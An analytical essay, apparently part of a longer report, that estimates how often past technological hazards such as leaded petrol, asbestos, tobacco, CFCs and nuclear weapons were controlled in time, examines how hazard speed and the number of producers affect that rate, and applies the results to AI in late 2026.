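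According to an estimate made for Greenpeace, a Dutch ban on asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the country about 34,000 victims, compared with the 52,600 expected between 1969 and 2030. By that estimate, more of the harm came from the 28-year delay after experts agreed on the danger than from all the years of uncertainty.

Industry was not the only cause. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, privately agreed in 1925 that the only way to control lead was to stop the public using it, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* called an outright ban on asbestos ludicrous, because asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. Asbestos does stop fires, so the claim was not absurd in principle, but it greatly underestimated the deaths. Millions of smokers kept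 buying cigarettes after hearing the warnings, because nicotine is addictive.

Much of this history comes from people who took sides. Herbert Needleman did some of the research that showed lead harms children, and David Gee once advised unions on asbestos. Their dates and quotations come largely from letters, official reports and court documents, which opponents can check, but their judgements about motive need more caution. Hansen and Tickner say some industries followed a deliberate strategy. The evidence for this is strongest for tobacco, because a court examined the companies' own documents, whereas some of the early statements about lead may have been careless optimism.

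### Which way speed cuts

Pessimists can argue that governments will do worse with hazards that give them only a few years to respond, because they had decades to deal with lead, asbestos and tobacco and still acted late. On this view, the chance of controlling AI in time is lower than a base rate drawn from slow hazards.

That argument assumes that a shortage of time delayed control, in which case giving people less time would make things worse. But the regulators of the 1930s had plenty of time, and the extra decades also helped the industries. By the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead, so a ban would have upset every refinery and most drivers, and would have been far harder than in 1925.

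A pessimist who estimates typical response times only from lead, asbestos and tobacco is also selecting on the outcome, because people remember those cases for their long delays. The response to ozone depletion was much faster. Chemists published their warning about CFCs in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later.

There is better evidence that people respond faster to sudden, visible harm. Leaded petrol allows a direct comparison because it caused both sudden and slow harm. Five dramatic deaths in one factory led to a ban in New York and a national conference within seven months, and then a halt to sales. The slow poisoning of the public, which did far more damage, brought no legal limits for about 50 years. The response to the poisonous medicine of 1937 was also fast, with a new American drug safety law the next year.

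This supports limited optimism about fast hazards. The halt to leaded petrol lasted only until a small study gave reassuring results. The first disaster must also be small enough to learn from. The first use of nuclear weapons killed more than 100,000 people, six years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, and governments have still not removed the danger. An AI disaster that killed a few hundred people might bring strict rules within months, but one that killed millions would come too late to be a warning.

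A criterion that kept only fast hazards would exclude lead, asbestos and tobacco, the failures that pessimists cite most, so it would favour the optimists, as the novelty threshold does. Pessimists who say that AI is too fast for the past to be a guide have to give up these three cases as evidence or explain what they show about something other than speed. A good explanation is that they show what happens when a rich industry disputes a harm that few people can see.

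### How fast AI is moving

AI's abilities are improving extremely quickly on some measures. "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all of the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). It also scored 95.8 per cent on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, on which OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 per cent in May 2025.

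A score can rise sharply while the underlying ability grows steadily. Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent chance of solving a task, and its odds of success triple every month. Its score is 8 per cent after two months, 45 per cent after four, 88 per cent after six and nearly 99 per cent after eight. Someone who checked only at the start and the end would see a sudden jump.

Google DeepMind's experience is consistent with this. Decrypt (October 2026), in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", reported that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. The News International (November 2026), in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases", reported that its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are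 hard to reconcile fully, and nobody outside the company can check the index.

People are adopting AI more slowly than it is improving. Gallup found that 53 per cent of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily ("How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work", November 2026). A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune ("Goldman crunches the layoff math", December 2026). Adoption is quick for a technology of this kind, but far slower than a rise from under 1 to 100 per cent in eight months.

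### Capability speed and harm speed

Capability speed is how quickly AI systems gain new abilities, and harm speed is how quickly those abilities hurt people. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not itself hurt anyone, because harm also requires that someone gives a system access to something important or uses it badly, or that the system gets out of control. Each of these can take years or happen immediately.

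How closely the speed of harm follows the speed of adoption depends on the type of harm. If AI damages people's health or skills through daily use, the harm can spread only as fast as people adopt it, and may stay hidden for years afterwards. Tobacco would then be a good comparison. If AI helps someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, one user may be enough, so adoption rates are almost irrelevant.

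For dangerous uses of this kind, the important question is how long companies can keep an ability to themselves. Epoch AI (October 2026), in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", measured how far models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones at hacking. If a closed model showed a dangerous new hacking ability, governments might have about half a year before the public could download something similar, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The committee that cleared leaded petrol spent more than half a year studying its 252 workers. But mass harm could come much later than the spread of the ability, and defenders can use the same models to repair weaknesses.

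The start of AI's response window is also open to dispute. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might give a machine a badly chosen purpose and find its action too fast and irrevocable to stop. The window has been open for 66 years if that was the first credible warning, but only a few years if the first credible warning was the first measurement of a dangerous ability in a real system. The choice of starting point matters more for AI than it did for asbestos, because much less time may remain.

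### Scoring speed without using the outcome

The compiler should classify hazards by the response window that informed people could have estimated at the first credible warning, based on how quickly sales or exposure were growing and how long the harm would take to appear. This is safer than using the length of the whole episode, which includes the response time. If episode length were used, hazards that were controlled quickly would count as fast and neglected ones as slow, so speed would seem to improve the chance of control.

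A single cut-off at ten years is enough for a list this small. A hazard is fast if its estimated window was shorter than ten years, slow if it was longer, and unknown if the window can't be estimated from documents of the period. Nuclear weapons are fast, since Germany or the United States might have built a bomb within a few years of the 1939 letter. Leaded petrol, asbestos and climate change are slow. Tobacco is harder to place, because by 1939 so many people smoked that a million deaths may already have been unavoidable.

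It makes sense to publish separate rates for fast and slow hazards, and to use speed to help choose which past cases to compare with a particular danger from AI. Someone compiling a base rate who is worried about an AI product that slowly harms its users can learn most from the slow hazards, even though the model behind the product may have improved in a few months.

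## Setting a threshold for the concentration of producers

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, so someone compiling a base rate might want to know how well people controlled other hazards that came from a few producers. Ozone depletion is the usual example, because a handful of chemical companies made most of the gases that caused it. People who cite it often add that climate change is the wrong comparison for AI because nearly everyone contributes to it.

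### How few producers can help or hinder

With fewer producers, a bargain has fewer parties. Five producers form 10 pairs, any of which might quarrel over who should cut output first. Twenty form 190 pairs, and the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol form 19,503. Inspectors also have fewer factories to visit. If all the producers switch to a safer product together, none loses customers to a rival that still sells the dangerous one.

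The economist Mancur Olson gave a strong reason in the 1960s to expect the opposite. He argued that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. Suppose a ban would cost five companies £100 million each and save 50 million people £20 each. The public would gain £1 billion and the companies would lose only £500 million. But each company would be willing to spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists to stop the ban, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save £20. Five companies can also agree on what to tell the public much more easily than 500 can.

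Both effects are plausible, so whether concentration helps is a question for the record.

### Measuring concentration

Three measures cover most of what matters:

- **Number.** The smallest number of producers that together make more than half of the output.
- **Combined share.** The percentage of output that the largest producers make, often the top four.
- **Cost of entry.** The money, time and skill a newcomer needs to produce enough to matter.

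The first two describe an industry on one date. The cost of entry helps predict how long that description will stay true, because a monopoly won't last if anyone can enter the industry cheaply.

The result also depends on whom the compiler counts as producers. China, the United States and India together emit more than half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, so three governments are enough to account for half. For fuel companies, the number was about 36 in 2023, and for the people who burn the fuel, it is in the billions. Counting governments would make climate change look about as concentrated as ozone depletion, since a few rich countries and the Soviet Union also used most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s.

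The best rule is to count the organisations that make the product, and to count governments only where they make it themselves, as with nuclear weapons. A hazard passes the threshold if ten or fewer producers made more than half of the output at the time of the first credible warning. Ten is arbitrary, but few of the seven standard cases are close to it.

### Ozone depletion

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about CFCs. They had worked out that ultraviolet light splits the gas once it reaches the ozone layer, freeing chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, releases it and reacts with another. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

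The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and roughly twenty other companies made most of the rest. DuPont told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health by damaging the ozone layer, and repeated the promise in a newspaper advertisement the next year. It also denied that such evidence existed yet.

CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents. Many shoppers stopped buying spray cans, other propellants worked well, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. For the other uses, DuPont found some substitutes, but they would have cost several times as much. It cut back the research around 1980 because customers had no reason to pay more unless a law made everyone switch.

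In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The next year DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It still resisted a complete end to CFCs. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

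Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was better placed than most rivals to sell the more expensive replacements. It may also have feared lawsuits, or a national law that bound American companies but not European ones. The timing of the 1988 decision suggests that the evidence mattered too, because profit can explain why DuPont accepted regulation but not so easily why it reversed its position within a month.

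Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before DuPont's final decision. Developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The agreement gave other countries several reasons to join:

- **Trade.** Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. Each new member made it more costly to stay out.
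- **Time.** Developing countries got a grace period during which they could use more of the chemicals before they had to cut back.
- **Money.** In 1990 members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries face in switching. China and India joined soon afterwards.

Members also tightened the limits repeatedly. Developed countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

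Members still enforce the treaty. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade with them in HCFCs, an early group of CFC substitutes that also damage ozone. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) says this was the first time they had used this penalty. A year later they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, the UN's Ozone Secretariat reported. Almost half of that is unspent money from earlier years, and the total is little more than half the lowest figure the treaty's technical panel recommended. Some donors had complained that the fund received far more than it needed in the previous funding round.

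The treaty's benefits to the United States, which did the most to promote it, also far exceeded its costs. The EPA estimated in 1988 that carrying it out would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Such estimates depend heavily on how one values deaths far in the future, but a ratio that high leaves plenty of room for error. Governments rarely get so large a return from a treaty, so the small number of CFC makers may explain less of its success than people assume.

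### How the ozone layer is recovering

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). These dates may soon change, because the full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

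The size of the ozone hole over Antarctica varies a lot from year to year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around Antarctica trapped the cold air in which ozone breaks down. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine as in 2000. The amount of these chemicals in the air is a better guide to whether people have the hazard under control than the last two years of hole sizes, which would suggest that the ozone layer was getting worse.

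The treaty has had problems too. A few years after CFC-11 production had supposedly ended worldwide, scientists noticed that emissions were rising. The main source was factories in north-eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). The episode shows why the cost of entry matters. Large companies had left the business, but a small factory could still make the gas, and it faced less competition because of the ban. Scientists caught the cheating only because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so a few measuring stations can detect unreported emissions.

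A larger problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Governments expected only about 0.5 per cent to escape and thought production would shrink. But this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). Reimann and colleagues (2026) put the share that escapes at about 3.6 per cent, and estimate that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

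HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses, do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them as well. World HFC output peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Ozone depletion still passes the test of timely control. Members of the Montreal Protocol have eliminated over 99 per cent of the chemicals they set out to control, and the damage is slowly reversing. But control has taken forty years of further bargaining, even with few producers.

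### Climate change

Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs were. CFCs were a small part of the products that contained them, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. People use them to make steel and cement, heat homes, grow food and travel. Burning them also unavoidably produces carbon dioxide, so sealing leaks can't solve the problem.

Governments have signed three main agreements:

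- **1992, the UN climate convention.** Countries promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Rich countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, but without a binding target.
- **1997, the Kyoto Protocol.** Industrialised countries accepted binding limits that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, and China and India had no limits.
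- **2015, the Paris Agreement.** Nearly all countries agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

None of them includes trade measures like those in the Montreal Protocol. A ban on trade in CFCs affected a few products, but a ban on trade in everything made with fossil fuels would affect almost all products. A country also gains more by staying out, because it avoids much larger costs and still benefits from other countries' cuts.

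Fossil fuel emissions are now about two-thirds higher than in 1992. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that they will fall by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. It attributes the fall partly to solar and wind power and partly to the conflict in Iran, which has disrupted oil supplies. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) also links the fall to the conflict. The fall may not last, because it depends partly on a war. Deforestation and other changes in land use add another 5.1 billion tonnes, bringing the total to 43.3 billion. Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026) points out that this is the most people have ever emitted in a year.

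Growth in emissions from all sources slowed to 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, from 1.7 per cent in the decade before. But the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the present rate. The year 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century and 2025 about 1.44°C warmer, although the 1.5°C target refers to an average over many years.

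Much of the recent progress has come from cheaper substitutes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China. China also makes most of the world's solar panels, so solar panel production is far more concentrated than fossil fuel production.

Climate change differs from ozone depletion in the number of producers, the cost of cutting back, the role of the product in the economy and the share of the benefits each country keeps. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences explains the result.

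### The other five cases

Leaded fuel is the clearest evidence that a hazard with few producers isn't necessarily easy to control. In the 1920s the Ethyl Corporation was the only seller of the lead additive in the United States, and only a handful of companies joined it after its patents expired. By the end, one British factory was making nearly all of the additive used in petrol for cars. Its owner, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to win sales. The hazard was not controlled until 99 years after the first warning. Governments could have ended the problem by closing a few plants, but the industry had funded nearly all the research on whether its product was safe.

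The cigarette industry was a similar case. Six companies made almost all American cigarettes when the evidence on lung cancer appeared. In December 1953 the heads of most of them met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response, and the newspaper statement of January 1954 followed. Their small number helped them resist for decades, but it also gave their opponents few companies to sue. In 1998 the four largest agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion over 25 years.

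Asbestos production was less concentrated at the start. Canada mined most of the world's supply in the early 1900s, but it came from many small mines, and thousands of companies turned the fibre into cloth, cement and insulation. A few large manufacturers later dominated the trade.

One state made nuclear weapons in 1945, and nine have them now. The United States and Russia own more than four-fifths of the warheads. It is very hard to become a producer because making the explosive material takes large, conspicuous plants, which is one reason the weapons have spread slowly.

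Recombinant DNA research began in a few laboratories, which is probably why a voluntary pause worked. But the technique was cheap, and within a decade hundreds of laboratories were using it. Control then depended on the conditions the NIH attached to its grants, which private companies followed voluntarily.

The table puts the seven together. The counts are rough, especially for asbestos.

| Hazard | Producers counted | Number making over half | Cost of entry | Result |
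|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded fuel | Additive makers, 1920s | 1 | High | Late control |
| Nuclear weapons | States | 1 in 1945, 2 now | Very high | No war so far |
| Tobacco | American cigarette companies, 1939 | 2 or 3 | Moderate | Late, still incomplete |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories, 1974 | A few | Low | Probable false alarm |
| Ozone depletion | CFC makers, 1974 | About 5 | Moderate | Timely control |
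| Asbestos | Mining companies, about 1900 | Probably more than 10 | Moderate | Late, still incomplete |
| Climate change | Fossil fuel companies, 2023 | About 36 | High | Unresolved |

Without recombinant DNA, six hazards remain. Leaded fuel, nuclear weapons, tobacco and ozone depletion pass the threshold, while asbestos and climate change do not. Neither of those two is a success, so excluding them raises the success rate from two in six (33 per cent) to two in four (50 per cent), if nuclear weapons count as a success so far.

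This looks like modest support for the view that concentration helps, but chance could easily produce it. If the two successes were assigned at random among the six hazards, both would fall among the four concentrated ones 40 per cent of the time (in 6 of the 15 possible pairs). If asbestos moved to the concentrated group, the success rate there would be 40 per cent, only slightly above the 33 per cent for all six.

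### Profitable substitutes and state control

A better explanation might be that control succeeds when existing producers can make money from a substitute. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs. Tobacco companies had nothing comparable to replace cigarettes. Substitutes for asbestos existed early, but other companies made many of them. Ethyl could not patent the alcohol blend that Midgley had praised. Oil and coal companies can invest in solar power but have no special advantage there. Of the five hazards that came mainly from companies, CFCs are the only one that meets this criterion and the only one that was successfully controlled.

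However, the criterion works only because the compiler judges the substitutes late. In 1974 DuPont had no profitable replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, and it stopped looking for one a few years later. Patents and research on substitutes surged after governments agreed on limits. Ozone depletion would probably fail the criterion if the compiler applied it at the first credible warning, as with the other criteria. If the compiler applied it in 1990, the criterion would partly measure how well governments had already responded.

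State control is a worse criterion, because a government that owns an industry can stop production but often has a reason not to. Governments own all the nuclear weapons and have avoided nuclear war since 1945. But a state monopoly in China makes more than 40 per cent of the world's cigarettes, and the government earns so much from them that it has good reason to protect sales. The Soviet state also mined asbestos on a vast scale.

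Adding a criterion after seeing the results is risky even when the reasoning behind it is sensible. A criterion that sorted six hazards by coin toss would have a one in 64 chance of matching the two successes and four failures. It would be equally likely to get all six backwards, and could then be reversed to fit. So one random criterion in 32 fits perfectly, either as stated or reversed. Someone who tried 20 unrelated criteria would have a 47 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits. People who know the history of all seven hazards have probably considered more than 20, even if they wrote down only one.

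The substitute criterion is still worth keeping as a hypothesis. The compiler can test it on hazards from the wider candidate pool whose histories were not used to form it. Until then, it should not determine which cases count.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public AI models, so by the simple count AI easily meets a threshold of ten or fewer producers. Building such a model from scratch is also expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and companies have spent far more on models since.

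But others are close behind. Some companies let anyone download their models, while the leading three keep their best ones closed and sell access. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap is probably wider when measured against the best models overall, because the leading companies also have stronger ones they have not released.

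The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that a leader's advantage may be short. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, AI companies would lose their key ideas about as fast as the project did, and rivals would stay close behind. He therefore thought it a mistake to delay safety work until just before someone builds a very powerful system, because the leader would have little time for it.

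The leading companies may not be cautious just because there are few of them, either. Another study in Hatz's review models a technology race and finds that it is particularly dangerous when rivals are closely matched. It also finds that safety work can increase the risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner. The CFC makers were rivals too, but they were selling an old product, and a common limit protected them all from being undercut. A company racing to build a new product could lose the whole market if it alone slowed down.

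Hatz also lists reasons why checking may be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, and people use it throughout the economy. In how widely it is used, AI is closer to fossil fuels than to CFCs. Scientists also can't measure the world's total dangerous AI in one place, as they can measure gases in the atmosphere.

### A threshold that AI may not meet for long

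AI has two costs of entry, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Only a few companies can afford to build the first system with a dangerous ability, but getting the same ability later may take no more than a download and some rented computers. CFC production had no equivalent to this second, lower cost, because every tonne of gas had to be manufactured.

The cost of building a system with a given ability also falls as chips and methods improve. Suppose a system with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to build today, and the cost halves every six months. After five years it would cost about $1 million. A compiler who counted only the leading companies might still find three, with far stronger systems, but by then thousands of organisations could afford to build a system with the old ability.

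Different dangers from AI therefore need different counts. If the danger is that a company loses control of its newest system while testing it, only the few leading companies matter, and ozone depletion and leaded fuel are useful comparisons. If the danger is that criminals use a model to attack computer networks, the count includes everyone who can get a capable model. That danger would be concentrated for only a few months after models first became able to carry out such attacks.

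The compiler should record the number of producers at the first credible warning and the number that informed people then expected there to be in ten years. Nuclear weapons had one maker in 1945, and most of the scientists who built the bomb expected others to follow within a few years. Recombinant DNA had a few users in 1974, and anyone who knew how cheap the technique was could have predicted hundreds. AI today has few leading producers, but nobody can confidently say that any particular dangerous ability will still have few producers in 2036.

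Concentration could also last longer than these examples suggest. Governments could forbid companies to release the most dangerous models for download, or companies could decide against it themselves. Governments could also intervene in the supply of chips. A few companies design the most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest circuits. Several proposals in Hatz's review would control these chips much as governments control the material for nuclear bombs. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, which might make compliance easier to check. But the states that already control the chips would decide who else gets them, and other countries would have the same complaint that many have about nuclear weapons.

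## How the success rate moves across seven standard cases

The table below shows the seven standard cases' scores on every criterion, with a reason for each. As before, a hazard is severe if informed people could expect about a million deaths or irreversible global damage, fast if its estimated response window was under ten years, and concentrated if ten or fewer producers made over half of the output. Novelty scores run from 0 to 6.

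| Hazard | Timely control | Eventual control | Real danger | Severe | Novelty | Speed | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Yes: treaty came before mass harm | Yes: over 99% of the targeted chemicals gone | Yes: scientists measured the loss | Yes: global damage | 4: new kind of harm | Slow: damage builds over decades | Yes: about 5 makers |
| Nuclear weapons | So far: no war since 1945 | So far: same reason | Yes: two cities destroyed | Yes: many cities at risk | 5: new bomb, new harm | Fast: a bomb within years | Yes: 1 state in 1945 |
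| Recombinant DNA | Yes: no epidemic | Yes: still none | Probably not: safe under looser rules | Yes: feared epidemic | 5: no data or theory | Fast: germs spread in months | Yes: a few laboratories |
| Leaded fuel | No: decades of poisoning | Yes: car sales ended in 2021 | Yes: lead is a known poison | Yes: nearly everyone exposed | 2: old poison, new scale | Slow: lead builds up gradually | Yes: 1 additive seller |
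| Asbestos | No: over 200,000 deaths a year | No: mining continues | Yes: injured lungs | Yes: cancers | 3: unfamiliar cancers | Slow: 10 to 40 years' delay | No: many small mines |
| Tobacco | No: over 7 million deaths a year | No: 1.2 billion users | Yes: lung cancer | Yes: millions already smoked | 2: old habit, new machines | Unknown: window may have closed by 1939 | Yes: 2 or 3 companies |
| Climate change | No, provisionally: harm has begun | No: total emissions at a record | Yes: measured warming | Yes: global damage | 4: new kind of harm | Slow: warming takes decades | No: about 36 companies |

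Asbestos and nuclear weapons count as severe only because later discoveries raised their ratings. In 1898 the evidence on asbestos concerned factory workers, and the 1939 letter to Roosevelt warned that a bomb might destroy a port. The Federation of American Scientists' *Poison in our Communities* cites studies estimating that even a regional nuclear war would kill millions of people immediately and hundreds of millions more through starvation.

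Of the three successes, ozone depletion is the most secure, because the damage is already slowly reversing.

### Seven lists from the same facts

Three of the seven cases are successes if success means timely control, and four if it means eventual control, because leaded fuel then counts too. The next table keeps these verdicts and changes only which cases are counted. The Jeffreys estimate is the number of successes plus a half, divided by the number of cases plus one. The range beside it covers the true rates compatible with the list at the 95 per cent level.

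| List | Timely control | Jeffreys estimate | 95% range | Eventual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA | 3 of 3 (100%) | 87.5% | 29–100% | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| All seven | 3 of 7 (43%) | 44% | 14–77% | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Without recombinant DNA | 2 of 6 (33%) | 36% | 8–71% | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Also without nuclear weapons and climate change | 1 of 4 (25%) | 30% | 3–72% | 2 of 4 (50%) |
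| Leaded fuel, asbestos, tobacco and climate change | 0 of 4 (0%) | 10% | 0–60% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Fast hazards only | 2 of 2 (100%) | 83% | 16–100% | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Fast hazards that were real and are resolved | None | None | None | None |

The top row supports an optimistic view and the fifth a pessimistic one, and both are factually accurate. The lists in between are easier to defend because each follows a stated rule. The list of six leaves out a probable false alarm, and the list of four also leaves out the two hazards whose outcomes are still undecided.

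The list of four is the strictest, and it contains only one success, ozone depletion. Its three failures are the products that pessimists cite most often, so its 25 per cent success rate comes from hazards that don't much resemble a sudden danger from AI. The fast hazards, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA, are more relevant to sudden dangers, and both count as successes under either test. But recombinant DNA was probably never a danger, and the outcome of nuclear weapons is still unknown, so excluding both would leave no fast hazards.

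The two tests of success disagree only on leaded fuel, so changing the test affects only the lists that include it. The effect is largest on the two lists of four cases, where the success rate rises by 25 percentage points.

### How much three successes prove

Three successes in three cases are limited evidence that people usually control dangerous technology. If the chance of controlling each hazard is *p* and the outcomes are independent, the chance of three successes is *p*³. Even if *p* were only 50 per cent, three successes would happen one time in eight.

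If we rule out any success rate that gives three successes less than a 5 per cent chance, the lowest rate compatible with the record is the cube root of 0.05, or about 37 per cent. A world that failed to control most of its hazards could therefore produce this perfect record. Freitas-Groff used the same kind of formula for inventions that had never caused extinction, but with a stricter 1 per cent cut-off. With that cut-off, three successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 22 per cent.

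The range in the table starts at 29 per cent rather than 37 because it allows 2.5 per cent for error at each end, and the cube root of 0.025 is 0.29.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, explains a shortcut doctors use for records without failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of cases, so if a new policy has caused no harm in 100 patients, the risk of harm is probably no higher than 3 in 100. According to the paper, the shortcut needs at least 30 observations. With 30, it gives a limit of 10 per cent, and the exact formula gives 9.5. With three hazards, the limit is 100 per cent, so the shortcut can't rule out any failure rate.

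Quigley and colleagues also suggest a formula for the best single estimate when an event has never happened, which is 2 divided by five times the number of cases. For three hazards without a failure, it gives a failure rate of 13 per cent and a success rate of 87 per cent, almost the same as the Jeffreys estimate. For the four failures, it gives a success rate of 10 per cent, the same as the Jeffreys estimate.

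Many textbooks calculate the range by adding and subtracting about two standard errors from the observed rate, but this formula works badly on short lists. For the list of six it gives a range from minus 4 to 71 per cent, although no rate can be negative. For three successes in three it gives a range from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that three cases leave no uncertainty. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the formula is unreliable even on much longer lists. With 40 cases and a true rate of 50 per cent, a range that should contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time does so only about 92 per cent of the time.

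For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either of two other methods. One combines the Jeffreys prior with the record and takes the middle 95 per cent of the resulting curve. They found that this works well except when every case is a success or every case is a failure. In those cases, they calculate the limit farther from the observed rate with the kind of power formula used above for three successes. The ranges in the table follow this method.

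A true rate between about 30 and 60 per cent lies inside the ranges of all five main lists, from the one with only the three successes to the one with only the four failures. Someone who believes that people control about half of all dangerous technologies in time could therefore attribute the result of any of these lists to chance. A somewhat longer list would not settle much either. According to Brown and colleagues, 13 successes in 30 cases, the same 43 per cent as three in seven, would still leave a range from 27 to 61 per cent.

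All these ranges assume that the cases are independent and that nobody chose them by their outcomes. The top list and the list of four failures completely violate the second assumption, because their members have only their outcomes in common. Their ranges show how much chance could explain if the cases were a fair sample, which they were not. The lists built by rule come closer to a fair sample, but the seven cases are on the standard list because they are famous, and no formula can correct for that.

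### What each criterion does to the rate

The next table applies one criterion at a time under timely control. The middle column leaves out recombinant DNA, and the last also leaves out nuclear weapons and climate change.

| Cases kept | All seven | Real hazards | Real and resolved hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 of 7 (43%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Novelty of 4 or more | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
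| Fast | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | None |
| Slow | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Concentrated | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The severity test does not change the rate because all seven hazards pass it. A compiler who used only the first rating of each hazard would omit asbestos and nuclear weapons, but the rate would fall only from 43 to 40 per cent, because one is a failure and the other a success. A rate can therefore change little when the list of cases changes a good deal, so a stable rate is weak evidence that the compiler has the right cases.

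Filtering for novelty and filtering for speed change the success rate most. Both filters remove leaded fuel, asbestos and tobacco, three of the four failures. The speed filter also removes climate change, the remaining failure, and ozone depletion, the most secure success. Keeping only slow hazards lowers the rate to 25 per cent. Tobacco is in neither speed group because nobody can say whether its window was still open in 1939. Counting it as slow would lower that rate to 20 per cent.

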